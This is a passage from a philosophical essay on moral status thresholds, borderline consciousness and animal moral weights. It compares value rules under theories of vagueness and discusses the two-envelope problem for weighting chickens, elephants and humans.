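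McMahan illustrates a remaining difficulty with a person whose capacities barely reach the upper threshold and a crowd of beings who fall just short of it. If no crowd, however large, could justify sacrificing the person, a tiny difference in capacity is again enormously important. If a large enough crowd could, the threshold no longer gives the intended protection, since everyone above it is supposed to have the same status, however narrowly they reach it. McMahan leaves the puzzle unsolved and ends by saying that our belief in equality seems to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations".

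### The moderate discontinuity view

Floris and Timmer also revise the account of moral status, by making two claims about any threshold:

- The Moderate Claim is that beings close to the threshold but on opposite sides of it differ only moderately in moral status.
- The Degree Claim is that when beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, the reason is their distance from the threshold.

In Floris and Timmer's example, moral status is the weight of a being's interests on a scale that goes up to 10, and the threshold is at degree 5 of the property. A dolphin at degree 4 has a status of 4. On what they call the strong discontinuity view, a three-year-old child at degree 6 has a status of 10, the same as an adult. But there was no good reason to put the threshold at 5 instead of 4, which would include the dolphin. They conclude that the child's interests should not count much more than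 the dolphin's.

They sketch three moderate versions of their own view, which agree with the strong view about beings below the threshold. The table's numbers for these versions are only examples.

| View | Status at degree *d*, from 5 up | Mouse (2) | Dolphin (4) | Child (6) | Adult (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong discontinuity | 10 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Small jump, then a rise | 5.5 + 0.9(*d* − 5) | 2 | 4 | 6.4 | 10 |
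| Larger jump, then equality | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| No jump, then equality | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the last version, the threshold marks only the point at which status stops rising.

The choice of view affects what we may do to dolphins. A harm of 3 to a dolphin has a weighted value of 4 × 3 = 12. On the strong view, preventing any harm over 1.2 to a person matters more. In the version with a larger jump, the harm to the person must exceed 2. Floris and Timmer think their view explains why entertainment and modest medical improvements don't justify harming dolphins or apes. They also think protecting a habitat such animals need to survive can outweigh expanding farming or tourism.

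The view also makes a vague threshold less important. Suppose again that the threshold could lie anywhere from 4 to 6. A being at 5 has a status of either 10 or 5 on the strong view. If equality begins at a status of 6, the being's status is either 6 or 5.

However, it is unclear how large a moderate difference may be. Floris and Timmer say that counting the child's interests twice as much as the dolphin's would be weak priority, and that strong priority means significantly more than twice as much. Yet the strong view in their own example counts the child's interests only two and a half times as much. They can reply that the exact limit of "moderate" is unimportant, but their argument against the strong view works only if that view's jump is clearly too large.

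In a note, they extend the view to the lower threshold, where beings first gain any moral status. This would help the agent with the single treatment. Suppose a barely conscious animal's interests have a tenth of the weight of a clearly conscious animal's. Treating the borderline pair is worth 2 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. Treating the clearly conscious animal is worth 10, so the agent should treat that animal in either case. But she reaches this answer by giving less weight to a pain because the animal feeling it is close to the threshold. Singer would object, because he counts equal pains equally.

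### Equality and superiority

Floris and Timmer think their view forces a choice between two common beliefs. The first is that all persons have equal moral status. The second is that persons have significantly higher status than other animals. Their argument has a simple structure:

1. An adult and a young child have equal moral status.
2. The child's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's, because both are close to the threshold.
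3. Therefore, the adult's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's.

We can put the adult far above the dolphin only if we also put the adult far above the child or accept a large jump at the threshold. Floris and Timmer reject the large jump, and they think hardly anyone would give up equality. They conclude that persons are not greatly superior to other animals.

Floris and Timmer's argument is valid, but its conclusion covers only animals near the threshold. Neither of their claims rules out a great difference between a person and a mouse. They give all the views the same line below the threshold only to make comparison easier, and a defender of superiority could draw a steeper one. For example, if all persons had a status of 6, the dolphin 5 and the mouse 0.1, persons would be equal to one another, and their interests would count sixty times as much as the mouse's. Someone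 who believes that persons are far superior to *most* animals can therefore accept everything Floris and Timmer say about thresholds.

A defender of superiority might also deny that any animal is near the threshold. Christiano thinks there is a real gap between persons and other animals. As far as we can tell, only persons can step back from the norms they follow, ask whether those norms are right and change them, as people have done throughout the history of morality and science. If even dolphins are far less able to do this than persons, the large difference in this ability could explain a large difference in status.

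But children pass through the gap as they grow, and some people with cognitive impairments never leave it. Christiano accepts that some human beings are not persons in his sense and lack the status of persons. Counting all humans as equals would require a lower threshold, and McMahan argues that one low enough to include very young children should also include some animals, such as chimpanzees.

The belief in equality is also harder to defend than it looks. Like Warren's view, the moderate views that make persons equal must explain why status stops rising at the threshold. Kirby uses Arneson's phrase "pressure of reason" for the presumption that it should keep rising. Shrinking the jump doesn't remove this pressure. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, tries to resist it by basing equality on a moral attitude we owe to human beings as holders of moral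 status. If he is right, differences in capacity above the threshold don't matter. Rogers (2026) argues that existing threshold accounts can't explain why the threshold matters and so end up making status proportional to capacity. He would base equality on the badness of social alienation instead. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, rejects equal status altogether, partly because some people have much more robust selves extending over time than others. Someone who agrees with Nulty can still hold that at least some persons have higher status than dolphins.

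The most doubtful step is the inference from the arbitrariness of the exact threshold to the Moderate Claim. Whether it holds depends on how wide a range of thresholds we could defend. If there were good reasons to put the threshold somewhere between 4.9 and 5.1, the dolphin at 4 would be clearly below it and the child at 6 clearly above it, so it would not be arbitrary to put them on different sides. Status could rise steeply within that short range, as it does between McMahan's two thresholds, without any two neighbours differing much. Floris and Timmer could still say that two degrees of autonomy are too few to justify such a large difference in status, but that claim about proportion needs its own defence. Their argument is stronger if the range is wide, as it may well be for autonomy, which combines several abilities in no agreed proportion.

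## Writing a value rule that covers borderline cases

So far, the agent with the single treatment has valued relieving an animal's injury at 10 if the animal is conscious and 0 if it is not. This rule gives a clear answer for the clearly conscious animal but none for the borderline pair. Williams points out that several wordings of such a rule agree about every clear case. Some of them also give borderline cases a definite value, even if nobody has decided where the boundary lies.

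### Counting blue things

Suppose Williams's bower bird, which values blue objects, starts with five clearly blue ones and no borderline ones. If it pecks right, it will have a sixth. If it pecks left, it will have two more objects that are borderline blue. Three rules could describe what the bird values:

- The plain rule counts the things that are blue.
- The truth rule counts the things of which it is true that they are blue.
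- The degree rule takes the degree to which it is true that each thing is blue, from 0 to 1, and adds these up.

When every object is clearly blue or clearly not blue, the three rules give the same number, so the bird has no reason to choose between them. The borderline objects make them differ. A gap theorist thinks it isn't true that the two new objects are blue, so the truth rule gives pecking left a value of 5, the same as doing nothing, and the bird should peck right. A glut theorist thinks it is true that they are blue (and also true that they are not), so the truth rule gives pecking left a value of 7, and the bird should peck left.

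A degree theorist can use the degree rule. If each new object is blue to degree 0.6, pecking left is worth 5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 6.2, which is more than the 6 for pecking right. If each is blue to degree 0.4, pecking left is worth only 5.8.

### How the word "true" makes a difference

Adding "it is true that" to a sentence usually changes nothing. If snow is white, it is true that snow is white, and vice versa. But gap theorists can't accept this equivalence for borderline cases, because it leads them into a contradiction:

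1. A gap theorist holds that it is not true that animal 450 is conscious. By the equivalence, animal 450 is not conscious.
2. She also holds that it is not true that animal 450 is *not* conscious. By the equivalence, it is not the case that animal 450 is not conscious.
3. These two conclusions contradict each other.

Gap theorists avoid this problem by rejecting the equivalence between "an animal is conscious" and "it is true that the animal is conscious". They must then distinguish between valuing relief for conscious animals and valuing relief for animals of which it is true that they are conscious.

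Williams concludes that anyone who thinks borderline cases make an outcome's value indeterminate needs a positive reason for choosing the plain rule. One possible reason is that pain is bad because of how it feels. The truth rule seems to add a condition about descriptions of the animal, and people don't relieve pain for the sake of a description. A gap theorist could reply that we formed this view by thinking about clear cases, where both rules always assign the same value. This is a fair defence, but it shows only that clear cases don't favour the plain rule and gives no reason to prefer the truth rule.

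### The treatment under each theory

For the injured animals, the plain rule gives 10 for each treated animal that is conscious. The truth rule gives 10 for each treated animal if it is true that the animal is conscious. The degree rule multiplies each treated animal's degree by 10 and adds the results. All three rules give 10 for treating the clearly conscious animal and 0 for treating none.

| Theory of vagueness | Rule | Value of treating the borderline pair | Best option |
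|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Truth rule | 0 | The clearly conscious animal |
| Gluts | Truth rule | 20 | The pair |
| Degrees, each animal at 0.6 | Degree rule | 12 | The pair |
| Degrees, each animal at 0.4 | Degree rule | 8 | The clearly conscious animal |
| Classical supervaluationism | Plain or truth rule | Indeterminate: 20 or 0 | Indeterminate |
| Epistemicism, with a credence of 0.5 | Plain rule | Expected value of 10 | A tie |

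The gap theorist's value of 0 has an unwelcome consequence if the clearly conscious animal recovers by itself before the agent uses the treatment. The truth rule then makes treating the pair no better than throwing the treatment away. Most people would surely treat the pair, if only because it is not true that the pair feels nothing.

The degree theorist's 12 is also the expected value for an epistemicist with a credence of 0.6 that the pair are conscious. Williams thinks a degree theorist's confidence in a borderline claim should match its degree of truth, so the two calculations agree whenever the epistemicist's credence equals that degree. But for the epistemicist, treating the pair is a gamble that produces either 20 or nothing, and an agent who dislikes risk might prefer a certain 10. The degree rule gives the outcome itself a value of 12, so a dislike of risk doesn't count against treating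 the pair.

### Classical supervaluationism

Williams (2010) notes in *Degree supervaluational logic* that people often call supervaluationism the most popular semantic treatment of indeterminacy, though there is little consensus about its logic. Supervaluationists can define truth in different ways, and their choice affects how much the borderline pair are worth.

Suppose the pair count as conscious on 60% of the sharpenings. If a sentence is true only when it is true on every sharpening, it isn't true that the pair are conscious, and the truth rule gives 0. If being true on one sharpening is enough, it is true that they are conscious, and the truth rule gives 20. If a sentence's degree of truth is the share of sharpenings on which it is true, the degree rule gives 12.

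Classical supervaluationists, whose view Williams favours, reject all three definitions. They hold that one sharpening is correct and that a sentence is true if it is true on that one. Unlike epistemicists, they think it is indeterminate, not merely unknown, which sharpening is correct. On their view, it is true that an animal is conscious exactly when the animal is conscious, so the plain rule and the truth rule give the same value on every sharpening.

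Both rules give 20 on the sharpenings that include the pair and 0 on the others. If the two animals differed enough that some sharpenings included only one of them, 10 would be a third possible value.

It is therefore determinate that treating the pair is worth either 20 or 0, but indeterminate which. This rules out the degree theorist's value of 12, which is wrong on every sharpening. A classical supervaluationist might still use a number like 12 to guide action, but she can't call it the value of the outcome.

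She could also rewrite the rule to give 10 for each treated animal that is *determinately* conscious, which would make the pair worth 0. Williams treats changes like this as revisions of what we value, which would need a moral argument. But the gap theorist who defines truth as truth on every sharpening gets the same 0 from the same sharpenings, and her word "true" plays the same role as "determinately". She seems to need a moral argument too.

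### What the definite values depend on

The truth rule and the degree rule can both give the borderline pair a definite value without drawing a boundary around consciousness. But the value depends on which theory of vagueness is correct, and philosophers disagree about that. An agent who doesn't know whether the gap theory or the glut theory is correct doesn't know whether treating the pair is worth 0 or 20.

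Even the right theory might not be enough, because the truth rule is not the only rule of its kind. Another rule gives 10 for each treated animal *unless* it is true that the animal is not conscious. It agrees with the other rules about every clear case. A gap theorist thinks it isn't true that the borderline animals are not conscious, so for her this rule gives 20, while the truth rule gives 0. For a glut theorist, this rule gives 0 and the truth rule gives 20. Each can therefore reach either value by choosing whether to require that consciousness is truly present or only that it is not truly absent. This choice seems to be a moral one, since it is about whether an unclear case should get the benefit of the doubt.

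The degree rule does better on this test. If it is true to degree 0.6 that an animal is conscious, then on the usual treatment of negation it is true to degree 0.4 that the animal is not. Starting from 10 and subtracting 10 × 0.4 leaves 6 for each animal, or 12 for the pair, as before.

Different wordings of a prohibition can also give different verdicts in borderline cases. Williams's example is a rule against breaking promises, but the same distinctions apply to a rule against causing pain. An agent might have a duty not to cause pain, a duty never to make it true that she causes pain, or a duty to make it true that she causes none. Suppose a scientist plans an experiment that would injure animal 450. A gap theorist thinks it is neither true nor false that the experiment would cause pain, so it complies with the second duty but violates the third. A law against hurting animals could therefore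 permit or forbid the experiment depending on how the law is worded, even though the same difference in wording would never matter for dogs.

Rewording also doesn't remove every kind of indeterminacy. Williams describes someone who must give a bag of goods either to an arts charity or to a charity for homeless people. She may know exactly how much good each gift would do, but nothing settles how much art is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. The indeterminacy comes from the exchange rate between two values, not from a vague word like "blue". The agent with the treatment avoids this problem only because every option offers the same kind of benefit. Williams adds that "true" may itself have borderline cases, in which case the truth rule would sometimes give an indeterminate value too.

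### Degree of truth and amount of consciousness

The degree rule is easy to confuse with a graded account of moral status. "Animal 450 is conscious to degree 0.6" could mean that the claim "Animal 450 is conscious" is true to degree 0.6, or that the animal has six tenths of some full amount of consciousness.

Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, uses the example of mass to separate whether consciousness comes in degrees from whether it has borderline cases. Some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has mass is never a matter of degree. If consciousness is similar, one creature can be more conscious than another even though every creature either definitely is or definitely isn't conscious. Like Simon, Lee compares consciousness to a light that is on however dim it is, so a creature that feels only a little is still clearly conscious. Lee also holds that consciousness could have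 borderline cases without coming in degrees.

Some researchers claim that it makes no sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another, but Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that it does. Lee warns that more intense or complex experiences don't by themselves make a creature more conscious. Similarly, a tree that is taller, older or has more leaves isn't more of a tree. He thinks that being more conscious would mean having more of whatever consciousness is, so we can't tell whether any creature is more conscious than another until we know what consciousness is.

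The two numbers can differ even if one physical quantity determines both. Suppose consciousness depends on how widely an animal's brain shares information, on a scale from 0 to 100. Animals below 20 are clearly not conscious, those above 40 clearly are, and the degree of truth rises evenly in between. An animal at 32 is conscious to degree (32 − 20)/20 = 0.6. A mouse at 45 and a person at 95 are both conscious to degree 1, though the person's brain shares information more than twice as widely. The degree rule therefore gives the same value to relieving equal pains in the mouse and the person. Singer, who counts equal pains equally, could accept this rule without ranking clearly conscious beings.

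An agent who also accepts a graded account might multiply the value of a benefit by both the moral weight and the degree of truth. If the animal at 32 gets a moral weight of 0.32 and a degree of truth of 0.6, both because its brain shares so little information, relieving its injury is worth only 10 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 1.92. That may be right, but she needs a reason to think the same fact should reduce the value twice.

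### Whether value should be proportional to degree of truth

The degree rule has the advantage of avoiding jumps in value. Williams (2011) describes Nick Smith's theory, on which a word is vague if things that are very similar in the relevant respects are also very similar in how true it is to apply the word to them. If "conscious" is vague in this sense, neighbours in the row from sponge to dog cannot differ much in how true it is to call them conscious. If the degree of truth rises by 0.01 with each animal from number 400 to number 500, the value of relieving an injury rises by 0.1 with each animal. Under the truth rule, the value jumps from 0 to 10 where it becomes true that an animal is conscious, unless that point is itself vague.

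Many other rules also avoid jumps. We could square each animal's degree before multiplying by 10, or take its square root. Both rules agree with the degree rule about every clear case, because squaring and taking square roots leave 0 and 1 unchanged. At degree 0.6, squaring makes the pair worth 2 × 10 × 0.36 = 7.2, so the clearly conscious animal gets the treatment. Taking square roots makes the pair worth about 15.5, so the pair gets it. Agreement about clear cases therefore doesn't support strict proportion.

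We can rule out both alternatives by requiring that a rule give the same answer whether we start from the degree to which an animal is conscious or the degree to which it is not. Squaring fails this test because starting from 0.6, the degree to which each animal is conscious, makes it worth 10 × 0.6² = 3.6, while starting from 0.4, the degree to which it is not, makes it worth 10 − 10 × 0.4² = 8.4. Square roots also fail. Strict proportion passes, but so do some rules on which value rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

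The agent may not need to decide among the rules that pass when she chooses between one clear animal and two borderline ones. All of these rules give an animal at degree 0.5 half the full value. So as long as value rises with degree of truth, the pair are worth more than the clear animal's 10 if their degree is above 0.5, and less if it is below. She only has to know whether it is more true that they are conscious or that they are not. With three borderline animals, the exact shape of the rule would matter, because each would need to be worth just over a third of the full value for the three to outweigh the clear one.

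It is unclear why a borderline claim about consciousness would have an exact degree of truth. The conference abstract *Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness* considers a model that works like the degree rule. The model gives a pain-like state a number between 0 and 1 for how far it meets the condition of being conscious, and multiplies this by how bad the state would be if it were clearly conscious. The abstract raises a problem with each of these two numbers.

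It is unclear whether a state can be a precise distance from full consciousness. Consciousness may depend on several features, such as how widely a signal spreads and how long the memory of it lasts. If signals spread more widely in one animal but are remembered longer in another, there may be no fact about which animal is closer to consciousness, let alone how close each is.

It is also unclear how bad an injury would be for a borderline animal if it were clearly conscious. The treatment example sets this at 10 because the borderline animals react just as the clearly conscious one does. But to make animal 450 clearly conscious, we would have to change its nervous system, and different changes might make the injury hurt more or less. Suppose that relieving it would be worth 6 after one change and 14 after another. At degree 0.6, treating the pair of borderline animals would be worth either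 2 × 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 or 2 × 0.6 × 14 = 16.8, while treating the clearly conscious animal is worth 10. The problem is worse for the trout. If "conscious" refers to a neural mechanism that trout lack, a clearly conscious trout would have a partly mammalian brain, and no one knows what an injury would feel like to it.

### Whether a borderline pain is borderline bad

Even if pain is bad, it can be indeterminate whether something is a pain without being indeterminate whether it is bad. For example, a runner may feel a tightness in her calf that is neither clearly painful nor clearly painless. She definitely feels it, and it is unclear only whether the word "pain" applies. For Animal 450, by contrast, it is indeterminate whether it feels its injury at all.

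Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, explains why cases like the runner's may be harmless. He assumes that states have precise degrees of painfulness, and that a state is a pain if its painfulness exceeds some threshold. Once we know exactly how painful a state is, the only remaining question is where the threshold for "pain" lies, and it would be bizarre to care about that for its own sake. The runner's tightness can therefore be definitely bad, though only slightly, even if it is a borderline pain. A value rule based on how painful a state is, rather than on whether it is a pain, would give the tightness a definite value under any theory of vagueness.

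We can't appeal to painfulness for animal 450, since a state that nobody feels isn't painful. The conference abstract argues that the badness of animal 450's state will be indeterminate unless a state can partly meet the condition of being conscious. If it can't, there is no reason to make the state's badness intermediate, and it would be arbitrary to count the state as fully bad, like a conscious pain, or as not bad at all, like an unconscious reaction.

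Schwitzgebel describes borderline experience as lying "somewhere between" presence and absence. On a sharpening view, this means only that the animal counts as conscious on some sharpenings and not on others, not that it partly meets the condition. A gap theorist has a better reply. She can say that a state is bad only if it is true that the state is conscious, and that the animal's state fails this condition. Her answer isn't arbitrary if she has a good reason for wording the condition that way, but we have found none so far.

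Andrew Bacon gives a more radical reply, which Spencer describes in order to criticize. Someone waiting for a cancer test result cares about it only because she cares whether she has cancer. If she learned another way that she didn't, it would be irrational to go on caring what the test showed. Bacon thinks we should treat every vague question like the test result. If you know exactly how old a fossil is, you may still be unsure whether it counts as very old, but on his view it is irrational to go on caring whether it does. He concludes that two outcomes that agree in every precise respect must have the same value.

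In the treatment example, "the agent relieves the pair, and they were conscious" and "the agent relieves the pair, and they were not conscious" involve exactly the same neural activity and behavior. On Bacon's view, it is irrational to value one at 20 and the other at 0, even for someone who is unsure which is true. The agent must give treating the pair a single value, based on precise facts such as how widely their nervous systems spread signals from the injury. She can do this without drawing a boundary for consciousness or assigning a degree of truth to the claim that the pair are conscious. But Bacon's principle doesn't determine the value, which could be 3, 12 or 20.

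Spencer notes that the view is very revisionary. Love, knowledge and beauty also have borderline cases, so on this view nobody could rationally care about them for their own sake. He argues that it is rational to care about some vague things, such as truth, for their own sake, but allows that pain may be different.

Consciousness seems harder to replace in a value rule than pain. Painfulness can replace pain because it is what made pain matter. But someone who learns that a signal reached 32% of an animal's brain will probably still want to know whether it hurt. A materialist can reply that there may be nothing more to know, and that the wish comes from thinking of experience as something beyond the brain. If that reply succeeds, the agent can value the spread of the signal directly. Otherwise, consciousness is one of the vague things we may care about for their own sake, and the plain rule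 leaves it indeterminate whether animal 450's injury is bad.

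## Setting numerical weights across many exact standards

A supervaluationist who values treating the borderline pair at 20 on some sharpenings and 0 on others could keep both values and give each a weight. Michael St. Jules builds a model of this kind in *Welfare and moral weights*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### A list of numbers for each being

The model replaces vague words with exact standards. Each standard specifies which features a being needs in order to have some kind of welfare, how developed each feature must be, and how to measure the resulting welfare. One standard might require a global workspace that sends information to at least twenty other processes, and another might require at least twenty-one. A third might instead require an attention schema, which is a brain's simplified model of its own attention. Someone who knew all the facts about an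 animal could work out its welfare on any of these standards, with a value of 0 on each one it doesn't meet.

Each animal therefore gets a list of numbers. We can write these lists without drawing a boundary around consciousness or ranking the animals in a single order. For example, a bee might score higher than a lizard on standards about learning but lower on standards about brain structure.

To turn the list into one moral weight, we multiply each number by a coefficient and add up the results:

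moral weight = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is the being's number on the first standard, and *c*₁ is that standard's coefficient, which is the agent's credence that the standard applies multiplied by how much the standard matters if it does. The credences can add up to more than 1 because several standards may apply at once. For example, someone might care both about how an animal feels and about whether it gets what it wants.

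If the standards are the sharpenings of "conscious" and all have the same coefficient, a borderline animal's weight depends on the share of sharpenings that count it as conscious. That share is one definition of degree of truth. The model is more general because it lets some standards matter more than others.

This method also covers graded views. Suppose someone gives a weight of 3 to any animal that can suffer and has at least 100 million neurons, and raises it to 10 if the animal has at least 80 billion. We can treat this view as two standards, one for each neuron threshold, with coefficients of 3 and 7. A chicken that can suffer meets only the first and gets 3, while a human who can suffer meets both and gets 10.

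Several theorems in decision theory and social choice theory support adding up the results in this way if we assume, for example, that the value of meeting one standard doesn't depend on which others a being meets. But the theorems don't determine the weights, and it is hard to see what would.

### The chicken and two standards

Suppose there are only two standards, and an agent has a credence of 0.8 that standard 1 applies and 0.2 that standard 2 does. A human meets both, and a chicken meets only standard 1. For simplicity, a being that meets a standard scores 1 on it.

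The chicken has 80% of the human's moral weight only if both standards matter equally when they apply. In the table, the importance of standard 1 stays at 1 while the importance of standard 2 varies.

| Importance of standard 2 | Chicken | Human | Chicken as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 200,000 = 200,000.8 | About 4 millionths |
| 1/10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.00002 = 0.80002 | Over 99.99% |

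The agent's credences are the same in every row, so they barely constrain the answer. Someone who thinks chickens probably meet the right standard could still give them almost no weight if she thinks the less likely standard would matter enormously if it applied.

Even slight doubt about whether the chicken fails standard 2 greatly increases its weight. If there is a 1% chance that it meets the standard, its weight in the second row becomes 0.8 + 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000.8, about 1% of the human's. An agent must therefore be extremely confident that chickens fail the important standard to give them a negligible weight.

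This protects animals we know little about, but not animal 450. The agent with the treatment knows which standards animal 450 meets, so the weight she gives it depends only on how much she thinks each standard matters.

### Standards that humans don't meet

Humans do well on the list partly because we wrote the standards. Other animals, aliens or artificial systems might have a kind of welfare that we lack. If the standard for it had a large coefficient, our interests would look small in comparison, as the chicken's do in the second row.

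One reason to doubt this is that people define suffering by pointing to their own. Discovering that water is H₂O didn't raise the question of whether something else might be more truly water. Similarly, adding neurons to someone's brain wouldn't make it more true that she can suffer. But aliens could define their own concept, "a-suffering", by pointing to *their* experiences, and they might find it vague whether a human can a-suffer at all. If humans and aliens could have each other's experiences, they might agree on how to compare them, and it might turn out that humans miss no important standard. Nobody can make that comparison now, so it seems overconfident to give no credence to standards that humans might miss.

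### Two elephants and a human

The importance of standard 2 was hard to settle because of a more general difficulty, the two-envelope problem, which is named after a puzzle about money. Of two envelopes, one contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one, which contains an unknown amount *X*. The other seems equally likely to contain ½*X* or 2*X*, so its expected value is 1.25*X* and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back.

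The mistake is easy to find if the envelopes contain $10 and $20. Switching gains you $10 if you hold the $10 and loses you $10 if you hold the $20, so the gain and loss cancel out. Switching looked attractive only because *X* meant $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

Brian Tomasik poses a similar puzzle about animals in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and a human are about to feel pain, and you can spare either the human or both elephants. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (Elephants actually have about three times as many, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum.) You are unsure whether to count each animal equally or in proportion to its neurons.

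- In human units, sparing the elephants is worth 2 if animals count equally and ½ if neurons count. The average is 1.25, so you should spare the elephants.
- In units of the elephant pair, sparing the human is worth ½ if animals count equally and 2 if neurons count. The average is again 1.25, so you should spare the human.

Tomasik thinks there is no problem if your uncertainty is factual. You might have decided that what matters is the firing of certain neurons involved in pleasure, and know how much of it occurs in humans but not how much occurs in elephants. The human is then worth 1 and the elephants are worth ½ or 2, so helping the elephants has the higher expected value, and you have no reason to switch back to helping the human.

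If your uncertainty is moral, you are combining two different scales of value. You can multiply every number on one scale by 1,000 without changing what that view recommends, just as you can measure a room in millimetres instead of metres. Before any multiplication, the expected value of helping the elephants is 1.25 and that of helping the human is 1. If you multiply the neuron view's numbers by 1,000, these become 251 and 500.5, so helping the human now comes out ahead. Since neither choice of scale is the correct one, Tomasik concludes that we shouldn't average moral weights across moral views.

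A lot of money can depend on the choice of unit. In *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Holden Karnofsky explains why the grant-maker had trouble dividing its budget between humans and chickens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they don't count. In human units, a chicken has an expected weight of 0.5%, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is worse. In chicken units, a human counts as 100 chickens in the first case and an astronomical number in the second. The average is also astronomical, so the grant-maker should act almost as if chickens didn't count. Karnofsky finds human units more intuitive but knows of no clear principle for choosing them.

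### Measuring in human units

St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, defends human units by arguing that much of our uncertainty about animals is factual. We know how bad a headache is by having one, and discovering that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion wouldn't make anyone's headache matter less. But we don't know how much of the same thing happens in a chicken. He compares learning this to finding out that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that the world contained more of it, but would value each glass as much as before.

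A chicken is also a poor unit because its weight might be zero. To express a human's weight in chickens, we divide by the chicken's weight, so any chance that it is zero makes the average infinite or undefined.

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) similarly defends a project that estimated the moral weights of farmed species for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The project assumed that only pleasure and pain matter, and combined several theories about how to infer an animal's capacity for them from its brain and behaviour. On every theory, a human counts as 1 and not existing as a subject of welfare counts as 0. Since the theories disagree only about evidence, Shiller thinks averaging them is safe.

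Measuring moral weight in human units tends to favour animals. Suppose that, for any given strength, we are at least half as likely to have a reason at least a hundredth that strong to help a chicken as we are to have a reason at least that strong to help a human. The chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5% of the human's. St. Jules thinks something like this holds on many moral theories, including some based on rights or duties.

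The defence assumes that there is a fact about what the chicken feels. Shiller considers the objection that nothing lies behind the brain structures and behaviour we use as evidence. We would then have to decide how to classify the chicken's states rather than discover what it feels. He replies that this would be a problem for the project's aims and foundations, not its method. That is fair, but animal 450 is in this situation on every theory except epistemicism and those that treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty.

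Fixing a unit can still help with vagueness. Every sharpening of "conscious" includes the clearly conscious animal, and relieving its injury is worth 10 on all of them. This puts the sharpenings on a common scale and rules out treating one as a million times more important than another. In the chicken example, keeping the human's value the same on both standards gives the standards equal importance, so the chicken gets 80%. But fixing the unit doesn't justify the 0.8 and 0.2. For animal 450, the agent still needs a reason to weight the sharpenings equally or unequally.

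### Problems with the human unit

There may be more than one human unit. Suppose you think a certain pain is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as the frustration of some important wish. Whichever one you use as the unit, the other has an expected value of 1.25, so the envelope problem arises even without animals. St. Jules accepts this and suggests making the comparison separately from each human starting point, then using a method that needs no common scale to settle any disagreement between the results.

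Some moral views also differ on more than what animals feel. If a Kantian says that only rational beings have moral status, knowing how a headache feels won't tell us how to compare her view with a utilitarian's. Shiller thinks we can compare views that have enough in common. For example, if one view values only pleasure and another values pleasure for the same reasons but also values autonomy, we can use pleasure as the unit for both. This works less well the more they differ.

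Human units may also leave out some conscious experiences. A brain might contain many overlapping conscious parts, perhaps differing by a single neuron, while we can report only what reaches the whole. If the number of these parts grew fast enough with brain size, one whale could have more moral weight than all living humans combined. St. Jules finds this absurd. He thinks how to count such parts is mostly a moral question, which human experience can't settle.

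The objection I find hardest to dismiss concerns symmetry, and a commenter on Shiller's post illustrates it with two spaceships. A human and an alien are drifting away, and you can save only one. Suppose moral weight is proportional to neurons, and a human has *N*. You think there is a 50% chance that the alien also has *N*, a 25% chance of *N*/10 and a 25% chance of 10*N*. The alien's expected number is 0.5*N* + 0.025*N* + 2.5*N* = 3.025*N*, so you should save it. But by the same reasoning, an alien rescuer should save the human. Each of you would let your own companion die to save a stranger, even though your situations are symmetrical.

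One reply is that you and the alien have different evidence, because each of you knows only your own kind of experience. Another commenter answers with a case in which the agent has no such evidence yet, because she has lost all memory of feeling anything. She must choose whether to help a human or an alien. She is indifferent, so she accepts a penny to help the human. Then she feels something, adopts human units and pays two pennies to help the alien instead, for a net loss of one penny that she could have predicted.

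A defender can say that a careful agent would avoid the predictable loss by starting with some expectation of how good or bad human experience might be, then revising her view of the alien when she learned what human experience was actually like. But the commenter notes that nobody who estimates moral weights seems to do this. We would have to ask whether our own pain turned out to be worse than we should have expected before feeling any, and it is doubtful that this question makes sense.

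### Avoiding a common scale

One way to avoid choosing a unit is to give every view the same range. The zero-one rule assigns 0 to each view's worst possible outcome and 1 to its best. In the elephant case, sparing the elephants has a value of ⅔ if animals count equally and ⅓ if neurons count. Sparing the human has values of ⅓ and ⅔ respectively. Both options therefore have an expected value of ½, and the agent may choose either.

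Tomasik rejects this as a general rule. Under it, someone unsure whether only her own welfare matters or every animal on Earth's does would probably have to be selfish, because she can bring her own life closer to its best much more easily than she can do the same for all animals.

He prefers to imagine a moral parliament. A faction that gives chickens two thirds of a human's weight and a faction that gives them a tenth could bargain and divide the available resources without agreeing on an average. Karnofsky proposes something similar for grants, with a separate budget and a separate test of success for each moral outlook.

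He illustrates the advantage with a hypothetical budget. Suppose a dollar improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while it takes $500 to improve one year of human life. If chickens have a weight of 0.5%, a dollar spent on them is worth 5 human years, 2,500 times as much as a dollar spent on humans. Then suppose a new treatment would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. That is 2 human years per dollar, a thousand times better than the usual human charity but still less than the 5 from chickens. A funder who always used the common scale would turn the treatment down. A funder with separate pots would pay for it from the human pot.

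A budget is easy to divide, but the agent can't split her single treatment between the clearly conscious animal and the borderline pair. If she expects to make other decisions, her factions could still trade this one for a later one, but otherwise one of them must lose.

### Ten quintillion insects

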